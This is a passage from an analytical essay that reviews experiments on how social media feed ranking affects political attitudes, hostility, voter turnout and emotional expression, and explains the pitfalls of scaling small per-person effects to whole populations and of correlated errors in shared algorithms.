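Courthouse News reported that *Science* published the criticism with an editorial and a letter from the original authors. The criticism applies most directly to the finding about untrustworthy content. The trial still fairly compares how a chronological feed and the ranking Facebook used in those months affected attitudes, but those months may not represent an ordinary year. Anthony Paik, one of the critics, concluded that companies can reduce misinformation by modifying their algorithms but may have no financial incentive to do so. If he is right, the episode is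 also evidence of how much a company can change what people see by altering its ranking rule.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. They recruited active users in the United States through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each of them to the ranked or the chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. About 85% of them said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

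Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the ranked feed, which was X's default, and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could study switching in both directions. Of those who began on the chronological feed, 580 switched to the ranked feed and 626 stayed. Of those who began on the ranked feed, 1,841 switched to the chronological feed and 1,918 stayed. The effects below are differences in percentage points between those who switched and those who stayed.

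| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. The issues in the first row include inflation, immigration and crime. Each participant had a score between 0 and 1 for how closely their priorities matched Republican ones. The average was 0.425 among those who switched the algorithm on and 0.378 among those who did not. The 4.7 points are the difference between these averages, not the percentage of people who changed sides. The 95% confidence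 interval, roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data, runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points.

Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on shifted the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. The algorithm affected which issues people thought important and their opinions on current events, but it did not detectably change partisanship (which party they supported) or affective polarization (how much they disliked the other party).

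The effects in the two groups probably differ, although a significant result in one and an insignificant result in the other would not be enough to show this. If switching off simply undid the effect of switching on, it would have lowered the first score by 4.7 points, but the score rose by 0.9. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 4.5 points on this 5.6-point difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

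To see what the algorithm promoted, the researchers used a browser extension to capture the first 100 posts each participant would see in the chronological and ranked feeds. Posts from news organizations made up 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the ranked one. Political activists' share was higher in the ranked feed, at 27% compared with 22%, as was the share of conservative posts, at 17.1% compared with 14.6%. Liberal posts also rose slightly, to 33%, so the ranked feed still contained about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones on average.

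That average covers large differences between users. The shift in attitudes came mainly from Republicans and Independents. Conservative posts already made up 52% of the political content in their chronological feeds, and ranking raised that to 54%. This seems a small change to account for the shift, and the accounts that people went on to follow may explain more of it.

Among participants whose follows the researchers could check, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed a conservative account at the end of the experiment, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Conservative political activists accounted for all of the increase in followed activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so accounts followed while using a ranked feed can change what the chronological feed shows later. After the experiment, the chronological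 feeds of participants who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not.

This may explain the asymmetry. People who have used the ranked feed for years already follow accounts it introduced to them, and they keep seeing those accounts after switching it off. The Meta experiment may have found no effect for the same reason, since it only switched the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues point to experiments in which people stopped using Facebook, and so also stopped seeing the accounts they followed there. One such experiment, in 2018, reduced political polarization.

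No one has tested this explanation directly, which would require turning the ranked feed on for a group and then off again. People who seek out a chronological feed may also respond differently to ranking. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other background characteristics, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it. The results also come from one platform at one time, about a year before its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump.

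### Moving hostile posts up or down

Other researchers have left the algorithm on and changed only the position of certain posts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that did this on X during the 2024 US election campaign. *Science* published the final version in 2025.

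A language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. About a tenth of the posts in participants' feeds were hostile by this standard. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed. In all, 1,256 people completed the study, 727 in the experiment that reduced hostile posts and 529 in the one that increased them.

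At the end of the study, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more hostile posts felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). The true effects could be close to zero or nearly double the estimates. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that changes of this size correspond to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility.

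The two effects are nearly equal, although the experiments changed exposure by very different amounts. In one, the extension moved down an average of 85 hostile posts per person per day, which cut exposure by 91%. In the other, it added only 11, which raised exposure by 23%. The effects may be similar because the added posts, which came from other participants' feeds, were unusually provocative, or because the first few hostile posts matter more than the rest. The intervals are also wide enough that the similarity could be a coincidence.

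Emotions changed faster, but the changes did not last. In short surveys inside the feed, people shown fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower out of 100, and people shown more rated it about 5 points higher. The survey after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions. About three quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience of X, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

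The first version of the paper found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. But according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people whose feeds had fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and gave slightly fewer likes. Even a slight loss gives a company that sells advertising a reason to leave the hostile posts where they are.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested this trade-off on a larger scale. Stray and colleagues held a competition for ranking algorithms that might improve relations between political groups, then tested three entries and two algorithms of their own. They used a browser extension to alter the feeds of desktop users on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. The sample was 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept the platforms' own ranking.

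One algorithm moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Another did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes, for example a liberal figure taking a typically conservative position. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

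Pooling all five algorithms, Stray and colleagues found that their index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a bell curve, this would move someone in the middle by about one percentile. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. Only two algorithms had a significant effect individually, the one that added news and the one that moved outrage down and constructive posts up.

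Time spent on the platforms changed little, falling by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rising by 19 on X. Users were somewhat less happy with their experience on the platforms, especially when the algorithm added news or challenged stereotypes. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy towards the other side, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news, even for the algorithm designed to improve that knowledge.

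Three of the ten outcomes the researchers specified in advance changed significantly. Ten tests at the usual 5% standard would produce 0.5 false positives on average by chance, so three significant results are more than chance would normally produce. The polarization result is the weakest of the three, significant at the 5% level but not the 1% level. It is somewhat more credible because the estimates for all five algorithms point in the same direction.

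### What X's own ranking selects

These experiments show what effect a feed could have by moving hostile posts, but whether X's own ranking makes people more hostile depends on which posts it selects. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli and colleagues showed Twitter users posts from the engagement-based feed and from a chronological one and asked how each post made them feel. People tended to feel better about their own political side and worse about the other after seeing posts the algorithm had chosen. However, reactions to single posts are weak evidence of a lasting change.

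In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that X's ranking treats outrage as interest. They recruited 715 active American users in September and October 2024. Participants completed a questionnaire on 19 values, such as tolerance and dominance, and installed an extension that collected both their ranked feed and the feed of accounts they followed. The researchers then scored the posts in each feed on the same values.

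Posts from the accounts people followed reflected their stated values, but the ranking was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values. In an interview for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein attributed this mainly to replies. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts they objected to, and the algorithm seemed to learn more from replies than from more common signals. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, and Epstein declined to guess why. Stanford HAI describes the finding more broadly, as people engaging more with content they disagree with, but most participants liked and reposted posts that matched their values.

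This study did not randomize anything. It shows what the algorithm puts in front of people but does not estimate how their attitudes change as a result. X has also changed the rule since. Nikita Bier, formerly the company's head of product, responded to 404 Media's report by confirming that angry replies had been bringing people more of the same material. He said that X had boosted the reply predictor fifteenfold for friends' posts a month earlier and that, by his own figure, this had cut such material by an order of magnitude. The boost is presumably the increase in the reply weight described earlier, which added 15 to the weight rather than multiplying it by 15.

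### Why the results differ

Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* presents the findings of Piccardi and colleagues as contradicting the earlier ones from Facebook and Instagram. The findings do conflict if each study is taken to answer whether algorithms polarize people, but the studies made different changes and measured different things.

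| Experiment | Change to the feed | Time | Affective polarization | Other political outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked to chronological (Facebook, Instagram) | 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological to ranked (X) | 7 weeks | No detectable change | More conservative views on policy and news |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked to chronological (X) | 7 weeks | No detectable change | No detectable change |
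| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down or added (X) | 7 days | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party | Not a main outcome |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings (Facebook, Reddit, X) | Up to 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller | No effect on support for partisan violence |

The two experiments that switched the algorithm off had similar results, despite being run on different platforms three years apart. On X, switching the algorithm on had an effect, but none of these studies tested this on Facebook. Whether the algorithm was switched on or off therefore explains at least as much of the difference in results as the platform does.

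Re-ranking changed affective polarization, while switching on X's algorithm did not. The direction of the switch does not explain this difference. Chronological and ranked feeds vary in many ways at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, the chronological feed had more untrustworthy content but less incivility. In the re-ranking experiment, Piccardi and colleagues changed only the amount of one kind of content, which they expected to affect feelings towards the other party. Such a targeted change is more likely to have a measurable effect on those feelings.

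Limited precision may also explain part of the disagreement. When Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm on, their combined index of partisanship and affective polarization changed by −0.004 standard deviations. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.035 in either direction, so an effect as large as the 0.027 that Stray and colleagues report would fit within it. The two indices are not identical, but both studies could be right if the effect is real and too small for Gauthier and colleagues to have detected.

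Longer exposure to a changed feed doesn't seem to produce a proportionally larger effect. Piccardi and colleagues found a change of about 2 degrees in feelings towards the other party after one week. At that rate, six months would have produced a change of about 55 degrees. Stray and colleagues, with different algorithms, found a change of 1.5 degrees over up to six months. They suspect that their participants had reached a new equilibrium, because industry experience suggests that users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking. These results count against the idea that the effects of hundreds of daily nudges simply add up, at least for feelings towards the other party. They don't rule out slow change over many years, which experiments of this length couldn't detect.

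### From a few thousand people to everyone

An effect per person should be multiplied by the number of people it applies to, which may be smaller than an algorithm's total reach. Suppose a service has 100 million American users, divided between ranked and chronological feeds in the same proportions as Gauthier and colleagues' participants. The estimate applies only to the 24 million who start on the chronological feed. If switching on the algorithm makes 3.7% of them follow a conservative account who otherwise wouldn't, switching them all would create about 890,000 such followers. The confidence interval of 0.5 to 7.0 points gives a range of 120,000 to 1.7 million. Multiplying by all 100 million users would give 3.7 million, but that would wrongly include people already on the ranked feed.

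Even the corrected figure assumes that one person's feed has no effect on anyone else. In a trial, a few thousand people get a new feed while their friends, and the people whose posts they read, keep the old one. If a company changes everyone's feed, those people's feeds change too. Milli and colleagues note that the 2020 election study did not cover what they call "general equilibrium" effects, such as changes in what people post once different material ranks higher.

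A simple model shows how far the two situations can diverge. Let d be the effect that a trial measures, and let s be the fraction of any change in other people that passes to each person through what they share and write. If everyone's feed changes, the first effect d produces a second effect of s × d, which produces a third of s × s × d, and so on. If s lies between −1 and 1, the sum is

effect per person when everyone's feed changes = d / (1 − s)

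If the effect d is 2 degrees and s is 0.25, the total is 2 / 0.75, or about 2.7 degrees. If s is −0.25, because other people's changes partly offset the effect, the total is 2 / 1.25, or 1.6 degrees. A trial that randomizes individuals estimates d but reveals little about s.

Stray and colleagues expect s to be positive. They cite experiments in which less polarized users liked and shared less polarizing content, which would make their friends' feeds milder too. They also expect a larger effect because their extension could not alter feeds on phones, where most social media use happens. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither is a result of the experiment.

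There is also reason to expect a smaller effect, because the participants in these trials are not typical users. Piccardi and colleagues admitted only people whose feeds contained at least 5% political or social content. Gauthier and colleagues admitted only people who used X at least several times a month, and they warn that effects are probably smaller among less active users. Multiplying the measured effect by all registered accounts would treat people who rarely open the app as if they were regular users.

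Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. The 4.7-point result came from a sample of 1,206 people, and with that sample a result below about 4 points would not have been statistically significant. If the true effect were 2 points, any statistically significant estimate from a study of this size would be at least double the true effect. Platforms can run trials large enough to avoid this problem, as Facebook did in its early experiments on voting and emotion.

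When people compete for something limited, adding up individual gains can give a badly wrong total. For example, a video service might test a rule favouring small creators on 1% of its viewers and find that the favoured creators get 10% more views from them. Applying the rule to everyone could greatly change who gets views without increasing total viewing, because the extra views may all be views that other creators lose.

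A company could learn more by randomizing whole groups of friends, so that most of the people a participant hears from also have the new feed. Researchers with a browser extension can't easily do this, because they can alter only the feeds of volunteers who install it. They can wait for the company to change everyone's feed at once, as Meta did after the 2020 election, but then no comparable group keeps the old feed. When Meta made its change, the election and its aftermath were also affecting what people posted.

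## When a small average effect decides a large outcome

Some outcomes do not grow in proportion to the number of people a system influences. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) uses this result to explain why a very small effect on turnout can matter. A small change in behaviour has leverage when its outcome is disproportionately large. This can happen because the outcome depends on a threshold, or because a small average hides severe effects on a few people.

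### Thresholds

Suppose a feed leads 0.1% of 100 million eligible voters to vote for party A instead of staying at home. Those 100,000 extra votes change the winner if A would otherwise have lost the national count by 60,000, but they change only the margin if A would have lost by three million or won anyway.

Where the votes fall also matters when each state is counted separately. An extra 0.1% spread evenly across the states would have come to about 6,000 votes in Florida in 2000, eleven times Bush's margin. In Wisconsin in 2016, it would have come to about 3,000, but Hillary Clinton lost the state by just under 23,000, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, but even 3,000 switches would not have been enough.

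Most elections are not close. If A's result is equally likely to be anything from a ten-point defeat to a ten-point win, a push of 0.1 points changes the winner only when A would have lost by less than 0.1. That happens in 0.1/20 of elections, or one in 200. Pushing in a thousand such elections would change the winner in about five. Someone who could predict which elections would be close could change many more with the same number of pushes.

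### Facebook's voting message

Bond and colleagues tested whether a message on Facebook could raise turnout. On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, about 60 million adult users saw a message at the top of their feeds. It encouraged them to vote, linked to a list of polling places, offered an "I Voted" button and showed pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,000 users, chosen at random, saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

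Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with their friends' faces than among those who saw no message. The version without faces had no measurable effect. The effect also seemed to spread between close friends. For each close friend who received the message, a person was 0.224 points more likely to vote, and users had about ten close friends on average. Messages to friends who weren't close had no detectable effect on a person's turnout.

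Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election.

| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on turnout of people assigned the message | +0.39 points | +0.24 points |
| Extra votes, direct | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Extra votes through close friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |
| Extra votes, total | 340,000 | 270,000 |

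The direct figure for 2010 is lower than 0.39% of 60 million, which is 234,000, because of how Jones and colleagues calculate it. They multiply the effect by the number of recipients whose voting records they could match, then divide by 0.40, because the records covered about 40% of the country's registered voters. For 2010 this gives 0.0039 × 6.3 million / 0.40, or about 61,000. The method assumes that the message had no effect on anyone whose record could not have been matched, so the true number may be higher. With the published margin of error on the 0.39 points, the method gives a range of about 9,000 to 114,000 direct votes.

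The figures for friends are less certain. In 2010, chance could have produced an apparent effect of up to 0.174 points per close friend, not far below the 0.224 observed. Bond and colleagues call their cut-off for a close friend arbitrary, and the 2012 study used a stricter one. The direct effect in 2012, 0.17 points, was not statistically significant until the researchers controlled for whether people had voted in 2010.

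The main message in both experiments was a banner above the feed, so neither tested a ranking rule. In 2012, the researchers separately tested stories within the feed about friends who had voted, and found no detectable effect on the turnout of the viewers or their close friends. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what a company can achieve by controlling its users' screens than of the effects of ranking.

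### Showing the message to one side

The totals count extra votes but don't show which candidates received them. Facebook can predict which party a person supports from the pages she likes. In *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*, published in The New Republic, Harvard law professor Zittrain (2014) imagines that Mark Zuckerberg has a favourite candidate and shows the voting message only to people likely to agree with him. Zittrain calls this digital gerrymandering.

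Suppose a state has four million Facebook users, divided equally between parties A and B, and a message raises turnout by 0.39 percentage points. Showing it to everyone produces 15,600 extra votes, half for each party, so the margin doesn't change. Now suppose the company shows it only to the two million people it classifies as supporters of A, and 80% of them are classified correctly. This produces 7,800 extra votes, 6,240 for A and 1,560 for B. That is half as many extra votes as before, but it shifts the margin by 4,680 votes toward A, which would have been enough to change the result in Florida in 2000.

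Zittrain thought the main safeguard was the threat that angry users would leave. But a feed has no standard version that would let anyone notice a change, and the people with most reason to complain would never have seen the message. He opposed a legal ban, partly because American companies have a constitutional right to present content as they see fit. He preferred to encourage companies to become "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those of a doctor or lawyer, including a promise not to personalize content for ideological ends.

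He offers no evidence that Facebook has done any of this. *What would happen if twitter sent consequential messages*, a later study of messages sent to selected users, includes screenshots of Google's home page with and without a voting reminder on the same day in October 2020. Two screenshots cannot show who received the reminder or why. To find out, an investigator would need Google's logs or a panel of users with known politics who let researchers record their screens.

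### Emotional posts and the argument from small effects

The other experiment behind the argument from scale did change what the feed selected. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes a test on 689,003 Facebook users during one week in January 2012. Facebook hid a share of friends' posts containing positive words from some users, and a share of those containing negative words from others. Comparison groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random. The researchers then counted the positive and negative words in users' own posts.

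When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. When they saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. Participants wrote an average of nearly 200 words each that week, so a fall of 0.1 points is about a fifth of a positive word per person.

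The largest of these effects are 0.02 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 51st percentile. The paper lists the smallest as 0.001, but this may be a misprint, because the test statistic beside it implies about 0.01 and the other three effect sizes match their test statistics.

Kramer and colleagues argue that the effects matter despite being small. They write that at Facebook's scale in early 2013, an effect of 0.001 would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotion expressions in status updates per day. They add that the findings are important for public health because emotions affect physical health. But the experiment measured only words, so it doesn't show an effect on health. A person can write a gloomier post without feeling worse, perhaps because a cheerful one would seem out of place. Kramer and colleagues reply that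 imitation cannot explain all the results, since hiding negative posts also led people to write more positive words.

The experiment became notorious, however, for how it handled consent. Verma, the journal's editor, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out. The users had agreed only to Facebook's general data policy.

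### Rare severe effects

An average fall of a fifth of a word per person could also come from a large change in a few people, which would have very different consequences from a slight change in everyone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feed causes one serious harm per 100,000 users. Among three billion users, that is 30,000 people. If each of them loses 50 points on a 100-point scale of well-being, the average falls by 0.0005 points. If everyone else gains 0.01 points from the entertainment, the average still rises, and a study that reports only averages will show a slight benefit.

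Experiments of the usual size cannot detect a harm this rare. If a trial of n people finds no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The largest sample in the recent experiment that switched X's algorithm on and off was 4,965 people. If a sample of that size had no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,655, or 1.8 million people out of three billion.

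Detecting the harm is harder still if it also has other causes. Suppose that ten people in 100,000 would suffer it anyway and the feed raises this to eleven. A trial would need about 16 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only the companies could run one, and it would be hard to justify exposing millions of people to a suspected serious harm to measure how often it occurs. Investigators are more likely to rely on medical records, complaints and comparisons between similar people who used the service more or less. These can cover enough people, but they make it harder to separate the effect of the feed from the reasons people use it.

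The figure of 30,000 is therefore only as reliable as the rate of one in 100,000. The estimate must include only the serious harms that would not have happened without the feed. Among three billion people, many suffer every kind of harm for unrelated reasons, so finding 30,000 users who suffered a serious harm would not be enough.

### Whether trivial effects add up

The million healthy years in Vendrov and Nixon's estimate are a sum of losses of about 36 seconds a day per person. One may object that the seriousness of a harm depends on what happens to an individual, and that nothing serious happens to any of these people, however many there are. If the sum is what matters, preventing enough of these losses would be more important than saving someone's life, which many people find absurd.

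The objection has some force, but it doesn't account well for small harms that add up. If a hundred services each waste 36 seconds of a person's day, she loses an hour. Each company can truthfully say that its own contribution is trivial. Anyone who judges harm by what happens to individuals therefore has to consider the combined effect on each person, rather than dismiss each cause separately.

Leverage does not require adding up trivial harms. If 538 people stay at home and the other candidate becomes president, the important outcome is who governs, which can affect people who never saw the feed. If one user in 100,000 suffers a serious harm, each of the 30,000 victims has a serious complaint. Someone who rejects the argument about the million healthy years can still accept both of these points. Anyone estimating a system's impact should say which kind of claim they are making, because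 evidence that a feed makes everyone's evening slightly worse does not show that it changed an election.

### Rival influences and fading

Other influences might cancel a small effect. Jones and colleagues expected their message to work less well in 2012 than in 2010, because a presidential election leaves fewer people to mobilize, and those people hear from many more campaigners. Their estimate for 2012 was lower, though the difference could be due to chance. Competition from other campaigners complicates the argument from thresholds, because the most important close elections also attract the most campaigning. A message is therefore probably least effective where a few thousand votes would matter most.

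A push can still matter when other people's campaigning is larger. If two parties push equally hard in opposite directions and reach a near tie, a small third push can decide the result. It loses its effect only if it reaches people the campaigns have already mobilized, or if the losing side notices and responds. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, published in 2025 by psychologist Robert Epstein's team (not the Epstein who studied X's ranking), argues that opponents cannot counteract an algorithm that a large technology company controls. This is too strong, because a party could knock on more doors without touching the algorithm, though it would have to know that it was losing votes.

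*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on political messages within feeds. For six weeks before the 2020 US election, Meta removed all political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen participants, while Facebook users in the comparison group saw an average of 23 a week. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, support for Donald Trump or any other main outcome.

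This is evidence against such advertisements having large effects on voters, but a small effect could still decide a large outcome. The paper gives 0.0069 percentage points as the largest turnout effect compatible with the data. But its calculations of votes per dollar make sense only if its turnout figures are proportions, in which case the limit would be 0.69 points, more than the effect Bond and colleagues found. The data on votes are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.2 to a gain of 4.2 net votes for a party per hundred of its supporters on Facebook who saw the advertisements. A study would need about three million people in each group to reliably detect a 0.1-point change in turnout. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the political impact was minimal at best, but that even very small effects could have made the advertisements worth their low cost.

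The effect of what people see may also fade before it has any consequence, depending on when they see it and how soon they can act on it. In the experiment that moved hostile posts on X, the changes in emotion had disappeared by the final survey. A voting message on election day largely avoids this problem because people can vote within hours of seeing it, whereas an opinion formed in June has to last until November. Robert Epstein's team argues that repeated exposure to similarly biased content produces increasingly large shifts, but the feed experiments on hostility towards the other party show little sign that effects keep growing in proportion to exposure.

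### Search rankings and millions of votes

The largest claims about small influences on elections come from Robert Epstein's work on search engines. In 2015, he and Robertson published five experiments with 4,556 participants from the United States and India. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, an August 2025 paper by Epstein's team, reports that these experiments showed biased search results can easily shift the preferences of 20% to 80% of undecided voters without their knowledge.

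In the early experiments, according to Reason, participants spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine to read about a foreign election they knew nothing about. The results favoured one candidate, and Epstein then asked participants how their opinions had changed. This shows that the order of search results can influence people who have no other information, but voters in a real campaign have months of news, conversations with friends and usually a party they already prefer.

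Percentages of this kind also need a stated denominator. If 50 of 100 undecided people favour a candidate before searching and 60 do afterwards, the candidate's support has risen by 20%, but only 10 of the 100 people have changed their preference.

Epstein has used such results to estimate effects on real elections. He told the US Senate that Google had shifted at least 2.6 million and perhaps as many as 10.4 million votes in 2016, according to The Daily Signal's *4 Things to Know About Trump’s New Voter Fraud Claim*. He also projected that search results had persuaded 35,455 undecided voters in three congressional districts to choose a Democrat in 2018, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019).

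Nicholas Diakopoulos, a researcher at Northwestern University, told PolitiFact that Epstein's white paper gave too little information to judge how he had extrapolated from 25 days of searches by 95 people to millions of votes. Google called the claim inaccurate and said that others had debunked it.

The missing steps can reduce the total enormously. Take 100 million voters and a laboratory effect that changes the preference of 20% of people. Multiplying them gives 20 million votes. Now suppose that 10% of voters are undecided, 30% of those search for information about the candidates, and half of the changes last until election day. The total becomes

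100 million × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 300,000

These numbers are invented, and the calculation still assumes that every searcher sees results as biased as those in the laboratory, all favouring the same side. But 300,000 votes could decide a close election, so the concern can be reasonable even if the estimate is too high.

The dispute has changed little since. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a replication by Epstein's own team, reports that researchers have partially or fully replicated the effect several times. The 2025 papers extend the work to repeated exposure and to several platforms at once. These studies support the claim that the effect exists in experiments, but they do not validate the projections, which depend on how biased real results are, who sees them and how those people finally vote.

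### Saying what the product counts

Much of this confusion comes from multiplying a small effect by a large population without saying which outcome changes. Writing out the units makes the omission easy to spot. For Kramer and colleagues, the calculation gives emotional expressions per day, so a conclusion about public health needs separate evidence linking those expressions to illness. The same calculation for Bond and colleagues gives votes, so a conclusion about who won needs the margin and each candidate's share of the extra votes.

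Reaching a large audience is also not evidence of an effect. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reports three randomized trials in which digital campaigns reached many people from groups with low registration and got relatively high engagement, but had no detectable effect on how many people registered.

The population used to calculate a total effect also needs checking. A study led by Young Mie Kim of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published in 2026, used an app to record the advertisements that more than 10,000 people saw before the 2016 presidential election. Those who saw Facebook advertisements meant to discourage voting were 1.9% less likely to vote, according to the university's alumni magazine, On Wisconsin. The researchers estimate that the advertisements kept as many as 4.7 million people from voting, according to The Badger Herald.

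But 4.7 million is 1.9% of about 247 million, roughly the entire adult population of the United States at the time. If the researchers calculated the figure that way, they counted every adult as having seen the advertisements. The 1.9% is also less reliable than a figure from a randomized trial. Kim told Wisconsin Public Radio that the advertisers targeted Democrats who disliked their candidate or distrusted politics, and such people might have been less likely to vote anyway. Statistical adjustment can remove only differences that researchers have measured.

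Clinton needed about 23,000 more votes to win Wisconsin. If the advertisements lowered turnout by 1.9 percentage points, and everyone they kept at home would have voted for her, about 1.2 million people would have had to see them. If a fifth of the people kept at home would have voted for Trump instead, the number rises to about two million, or two thirds as many people as voted in the state.

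## When one system makes the same error everywhere at once

If a billion people each toss a coin, the share of heads will almost certainly be within 0.005 percentage points of 50%. If one coin decides for all of them, the share will be either 0% or 100%. Each person has the same chance of heads in both cases, so the difference appears only in the total. The same thing happens to a lesser degree in correlated deployment, where many people or institutions use one ranking rule, hiring tool or chatbot, and its errors affect them together and in the same direction.

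### A correlation too small to notice

Suppose a new ranking rule changes how long each of N people spends watching videos. Each person's change departs from the expected one by a typical amount σ, the standard deviation. The correlation between any two people's departures is ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if everyone departs by the same amount. The variance of the average, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

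variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

The variance of the total is the sum of σ² for each person and ρσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of people. Dividing this by N² gives the formula for the variance of the average.

| Number of people | Standard deviation of the average, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.001 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032σ | 0.045σ | 0.32σ |
| 1 million | 0.001σ | 0.032σ | 0.32σ |
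| 1 billion | 0.00003σ | 0.032σ | 0.32σ |

If the departures of a billion users have a pairwise correlation of 0.001, the standard deviation of their average is about 1,000 times as large as it would be with no correlation. Nobody would notice such a weak link by comparing two users, but its effect adds up over about 10^18 ordered pairs. If σ is 60 minutes a week, the average typically misses its expected value by 1.9 minutes, compared with about a tenth of a second if the departures are independent.

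Having many users doesn't guarantee that a system's errors will cancel. Once N is much larger than 1/ρ, adding people barely reduces the standard deviation of the average error, which stays close to σ√ρ. With a correlation of 0.001, the errors of a billion people average out no better than those of 1,000 independent people.

A constant bias adds up even when errors are uncorrelated. If a billion shopkeepers own unrelated scales that each read 1% too high on average, customers as a whole overpay by 1%. The variance formula leaves this out because it measures only departures from the expected value.

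After a single update, a shared error and a bias look alike because both shift everyone's average. The difference appears over many updates. If 50 updates have independent shared errors of about 1.9 minutes each, those errors typically average out to about 0.27 minutes, while a bias of 1.9 minutes stays the same size.

### Many employers, one ranking

Much of the research on shared systems concerns hiring, where a few companies sell screening software to many employers. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) cites one vendor, HireVue, with 700 client companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100.

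Critics of this concentration usually compare it to planting a single crop, which does well until a disease arrives. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing unexpected happens.

Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under two conditions, there is always some algorithm that each firm is better off adopting, regardless of what its rival does, even though the two firms together would hire better people if both kept their evaluators. The first condition is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings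 disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second choice. The other is that a firm hiring second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

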